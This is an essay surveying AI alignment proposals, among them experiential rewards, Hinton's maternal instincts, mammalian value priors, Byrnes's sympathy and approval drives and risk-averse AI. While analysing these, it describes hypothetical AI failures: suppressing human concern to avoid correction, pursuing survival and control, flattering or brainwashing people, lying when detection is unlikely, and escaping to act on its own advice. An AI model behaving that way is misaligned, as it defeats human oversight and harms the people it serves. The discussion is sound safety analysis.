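The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want rewards to come from the results of actions rather than from people's opinions of an answer. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they suggest that a fitness assistant could be rewarded according to the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and a Spanish tutor according to exam results. The reward function would then be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction.

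LeCun relies on a cost function that can't change, whereas Silver and Sutton rely on a reward function that people can correct. They say that if a system began making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes replied that the essay leaves the alignment problem unsolved, as he had said of LeCun's design. A step counter can record shaking as walking, and a student can get a good exam result by cheating. Correction would help with mistakes like these, which users can notice, so the approach could improve fidelity in everyday products. A more capable system would have a reason to prevent signs of concern, because they lead to changes that reduce its reward. Unless it also cares about the people who are concerned, correction works only while they can see what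 it is doing.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, takes the danger of losing control more seriously. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports that Hinton wants developers to give AI systems the instincts of a mother, because a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also sees a chance for international cooperation, since every country would want AI that supports people rather than replacing them.

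Hinton expects the instinct to last even in a system that could rewrite itself, because a caring system wouldn't want people to die. A mother would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her baby, since she could foresee what would happen to the baby. This is a good argument that the instinct would be stable, but it applies to any goal. A system that cared only about a bank balance would refuse to stop caring about it for the same reason. By this argument, a system would keep whatever values it has by the time it can change itself, but that doesn't help developers get those values right beforehand.

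Hinton's idea of giving AI systems parental instincts also leaves out how to build them. Researchers have found cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, but an AI system has no such cells, so someone would have to specify what they compute. LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. He noted that parental instincts also lead people to protect and befriend helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. Hinton's idea depends on similar spillover, because people wouldn't be the AI system's offspring. But such spillover isn't very reliable, since people still eat other animals.

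Byrnes sees little use in designing love for humanity as a separate drive. He thinks that love depends on its own brain circuits, but that the engineering principles behind it are not interestingly different from those behind sympathy and the wish for approval.

Another drawback of the comparison with a baby is that adults want to make their own decisions, including some that a loving parent would forbid. A good mother overrules her baby all the time, and the baby controls her mostly by crying. A system could love people as a mother loves a newborn and still leave them with very little say in their lives.

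### Seven emotions to start from

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) start from the idea that an AI system should work out what people value by watching what they do, because any list of values a programmer wrote would contain mistakes. Such a system needs an initial guess about those values, and they propose basing it on emotions that all mammals share. They divide human values into mammalian values, human thinking, and several thousand years of social and cultural change.

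For the mammalian part they use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven.

| System | What it leads an animal to do | Parts of the brain that Sarma and Hay link to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, look for food or safety | Dopamine system |
| Rage | Attack a particular threat | Amygdala, hypothalamus, midbrain |
| Fear | Freeze, then flee | Amygdala, hypothalamus, midbrain |
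| Lust | Court and mate | Hypothalamus |
| Care | Look after offspring and loved ones | Hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| Panic and grief | Seek company after a separation | Midbrain, septal area, part of the cortex |
| Play | Make friends and practise skills | Thalamus |

A good initial guess lets the system learn from fewer examples, which makes it less likely to make a harmful mistake while it is still learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious, fails to notice that anyone loves it, and serves it for dinner. Suppose that seeing someone stroke the pet is three times as likely if the family loves it as if they are fattening it. A robot that starts at even odds needs to see this three times to reach odds of 27 to 1, or about 96 percent confidence that they love it. A robot that already expects mammals to form attachments might start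 at 9 to 1 and reach the same confidence after seeing it once.

This is an artificial version of an evolved prior. It could improve fidelity, by making mistakes about people's wishes rarer, and perhaps uniformity, since every copy would start from the same guess. It is less useful where people disagree with each other. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures may be like one between a friend who wants Indian food and another who wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. But two people who disagree about whether one of them may own the other have no option that suits both.

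An initial guess about what people care about also doesn't give a system a reason to care about it. The sociopaths Byrnes describes could predict which acts other people would consider honourable but were unmoved by them. Sarma and Hay rely on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that the machine's only purpose must be to realise human values. That principle supplies all the motivation in their scheme, and the seven emotions don't help an engineer build it into the machine.

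Language models have since made Sarma and Hay's proposal look less necessary. Their thought experiment was a system with a mammalian core that studied all of human literature and cinema. Pretraining gives a model much of that study without the core, and a current model hardly needs to be told that people love their pets. But it might lack the motive to act on that knowledge, as the sociopaths did.

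### Why sympathy isn't enough

Byrnes describes the motive itself in the most detail. His 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* sets out what he would tell programmers who had built a powerful brain-like AGI and found it ruthless. In his scenario, other groups are at most a year or two behind, and it is too late for a treaty to stop them. He expects this situation to end badly and is looking for the least hopeless plan. He argues that if people can bring about a good future, then machines that resemble them closely enough must be able to as well.

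Byrnes would start from two of the social rewards in his theory of the brain. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is pleased with you. He thinks Sympathy Reward would be disastrous alone.

Suppose a system looks after 100 people, and its reward is the sum of how good they feel. If each person averages 0.4 in ordinary life and would feel 1 on a permanent heroin drip, the drip raises the total from 40 to 100. If nothing else counts, a system powerful enough to strap everyone down and put them on the drip will do so. Byrnes adds that it might instead kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He considers this better than some possible futures, but he wants people who like their ordinary lives to be able to keep them.

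Human sympathy rarely leads to this, because in Byrnes's theory Approval Reward usually outweighs it. In the example, suppose the system also loses w points for each person who would be horrified by what it is doing. The drips are then worth 100 − 100w points, so the system leaves people alone if w is more than 0.6.

The system's pride has to depend on what people think before anyone has tampered with them, when the drips still horrify them. People on the drips are delighted and grateful, so a system that wanted their approval afterwards would have a second reason to start the drips. Byrnes finds the same problem in simpler goals. A system that wants people to be pleased with its answers soon will flatter them, and one that wants them to be pleased eventually will have a reason to brainwash them.

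Byrnes therefore wants the system to have a motive that concerns its own conduct as well as the results. He would like it to be honest because it takes pride in honesty, without calculating each time whether honesty is useful. Philosophers associate this way of thinking with virtue ethics, and goals defined by results with consequentialism. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to make a complicated goal written in ordinary language the ruthless aim of a brain-like AGI. Developers of language models have an advantage here, since they can at least train a model on written principles that it already understands.

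### Leaving out spite

In Byrnes's theory, the circuit behind sympathy and approval produces spite instead when its friend-or-enemy setting is at "enemy". An engineer could fix that setting permanently at "friend", which would prevent spite. Byrnes doesn't think the system would need spite. It could still stand up to bullies because it would sympathize with their victims and could make a sensible plan to stop them. It also couldn't escape its discomfort at someone's suffering by deciding that the person is an enemy, though it could still look away.

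Engineers who leave spite out of an AI system might have to put some back. In Byrnes's account, people recognise a feeling in others partly through having felt it, so a system that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests including a very small amount of spite, including it only during training, or finding a way for the system to recognise feelings without having them.

### How the drives might be built

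Byrnes doesn't expect empathy to appear without special design. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he says that brains easily learn to feel differently about somewhat similar things, such as tofu and feta.

His own design has three requirements. The system must have concepts of human emotions that the programmers can locate, it must use those concepts when it notices or thinks about a person, and the resulting thoughts must trigger the reward.

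For the first, programmers could copy the brain by giving the system its own emotions and letting it learn to recognise them. Or they could let it watch a lot of video, then search inside it for the concepts it has formed and label them. He leans towards labelling, though he thinks a full model of human emotions would help with either method, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

The second looks easier. Detectors for faces and speech already exist, and engineers could use them to direct the system's attention to people, as Byrnes thinks the brainstem does for a baby. He would tune them to people and not to animals. He reasons that the system would want what people want, and people mostly want animals treated well. This is less reassuring to anyone who thinks people treat animals badly.

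For the third, video of people would be enough to teach sympathy, but approval requires live conversation, in which someone can be pleased or displeased with the system itself. Unlike parents of teenagers, programmers could choose whose approval counts.

The Cleanup experiments tested only the easiest part of this, because they gave each player the others' exact rewards. A system among real people would have to infer how they felt. It could guess wrong, or learn to produce signs of happiness in people who weren't happy.

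### Three failures that Byrnes fears

A system with both rewards might care about the wrong set of beings. It might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the comfort of teddy bears. Human detectors for faces and voices settle easy cases, such as family members, but people disagree about whether to care about flies and can change their minds about bees after reading a blog post. Byrnes speculates that until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, people in the Near East saw realistic statues as alive, which would explain why they fed and dressed the statues. If so, people with the same innate circuits have drawn the boundary in very different places. Two copies of a system might differ as much, so this is a problem for uniformity as well as fidelity.

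The second fear is that decent behaviour depends on a slim chance of being caught. Suppose a lie would gain someone 1 point, but they would lose 50 points from shame if caught. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected loss is 5 points and the lie isn't worth it, but at 1 percent the expected loss is 0.5 points and the lie is worth it. People can rarely rule out being caught, but a system much cleverer than everyone around it might. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, so he wonders how honest he would stay if he had such an advantage.

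Byrnes also argues the other side. People feel embarrassed in front of Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch them at anything in the ordinary way, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. He also noticed that he minds being caught in a lie that wouldn't upset the other person, but doesn't much mind annoying people when he is sure he is right. His shame seems to be about being dishonest, not only about other people's displeasure.

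It is unclear whether such pride can last without real approval to renew it. According to *Social drives 1*, a desire persists only if it tracks a real pattern in the reward. People tend to go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. Byrnes offers a partial exception in Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and few people would agree on how to describe Lee. Byrnes concludes that pride can survive extreme power, but only in a system set up in the right way.

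The third fear is that a system's goals will slowly displace its virtues. A system that wants maximum pleasure for everyone and also wants to follow society's norms could satisfy both by gradually shifting the norms, over decades, until they allow heroin drips for everyone. Byrnes answers that a system able to plan over decades could also notice what it was doing and would object out of pride. He adds that very strong sympathy would lead to the drips and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so a range of strengths in between should be useful.

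With these invented numbers, the range could move. If the system discovered a drug that made people feel 5 instead of 1, the drips would be worth 500 − 100w, and w would have to exceed 4.6 instead of 0.6. Simple addition is cruder than what Byrnes has in mind, since he hopes that pride will shape which plans the system considers at all. Still, a balance that works with today's technology might not work with technology the system invents later, and nobody can test it on inventions that don't exist yet.

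### Taking pride in honesty

Byrnes's favourite version would make a system proud of finding and telling the truth. He distinguishes two ways a person can come to be proud of something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. In one, Bob's friends admire wine experts, so he becomes one. In the other, Bob loves the taste of wine, which leads him to admire people who know about it, and then to be proud of becoming like them.

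Teaching an AI system honesty through the admiration of friends is risky. A system that wants someone's approval succeeds whenever that person approves. Seeming honest wins approval as well as being honest does, and is probably easier to learn. Byrnes would instead give the system an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. He hopes it would then come to admire clear and truthful people, and take pride in being one. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty himself.

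This is one person's account of his own character, and he says he likes the plan partly because it feels familiar. Enjoying understanding doesn't obviously lead to telling others the truth, since many curious people keep secrets. Byrnes is also unsure of the mechanism, and he admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but had never met a human would propose anything so convoluted.

He would have the system give advice about the dangers of AI without acting on it, so that a mistake in its values would do less damage. People might ignore advice they didn't like, though, and a system that cared a great deal about the outcome might escape to carry out the advice itself.

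Byrnes also hasn't solved the problem of keeping the system honest over time. Some process has to label the system's acts as honest or dishonest. If the labels keep training it, new technology will eventually create cases where the labels are wrong, and the system will learn from the errors. If the training stops, the system will keep developing new ideas, and what it learned about honesty may no longer mean what it did. LeCun's immutable cost module avoids neither problem, because a fixed rule can keep producing labels after the world has changed. Byrnes leans towards continued training, with the system using foresight to protect what it cares about. Its stability would then depend largely on its already having the right values.

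### Do safe motivations have to be human-like?

Human drives are an odd model for safe AI, given how people have harmed each other. Byrnes agrees that nobody should copy them all, and lists teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking among the traits to leave out. In his theory, spite would be easier to remove than status-seeking because it depends on a separate setting that an engineer could change. Status-seeking comes from Approval Reward, which also produces the pride he wants to keep, so removing it would take a finer adjustment that he hasn't described.

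People also vary, and some make the world worse. Byrnes wants to use personality psychology to work out how differences in the strength of innate drives lead to differences in adult character. If he succeeds, engineers would know which kind of person to imitate. He says no one understands this yet.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that safe AI motivations don't need to be human-like. An AI system could have quite alien motives and still follow instructions safely where it matters. Human-likeness seems essential if the system will one day run the world with nobody able to correct it, because any difference between its values and ours could then shape everything. A system that only works as an assistant needs to refuse a limited set of dangerous acts in the situations it actually meets. Developers who follow Carlsmith would aim for stable behavior in those situations and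 could tolerate a looser match to human values elsewhere.

His argument fits today's language models better than Byrnes's scenario. Developers can test a model on many of the situations it will meet, and its connections don't change while it is in use. Brain-like AGI would keep learning, and its inventions might lead to situations that no one had tested. But a system with human-like drives would face the same untested situations, so the objection favours Byrnes's approach only if human drives generalise better than alien ones.

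One example of a motive that isn't particularly human came up in the comments on Byrnes's notes. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose AI systems that prefer small certain gains to large uncertain ones, whatever else they want. Suppose a payment of x dollars is worth

1 − e^(−x/100)

to such a system. A payment of $100 is worth 0.63, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. An even chance of taking over the world is therefore worth at most 0.5, so the system would rather have the $100. A system that cared equally about every extra dollar would hold out for half the world.

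Byrnes replied that the same caution could lead the system to give pleasing advice instead of honest advice. Suppose its owners ask how to stop a dangerous AI system that a rival is building, and will pay $100 for advice that convinces them. Pleasing but useless advice is certain to earn the money, which is worth 0.63 to the system, even if the rival's system later destroys everyone. Honest advice with only a 40 percent chance of convincing them is worth at most 0.4. The commenter answered that people could follow the system's advice without having to be convinced. Byrnes thought they would then give up the control that made their $100 worth anything to the system.
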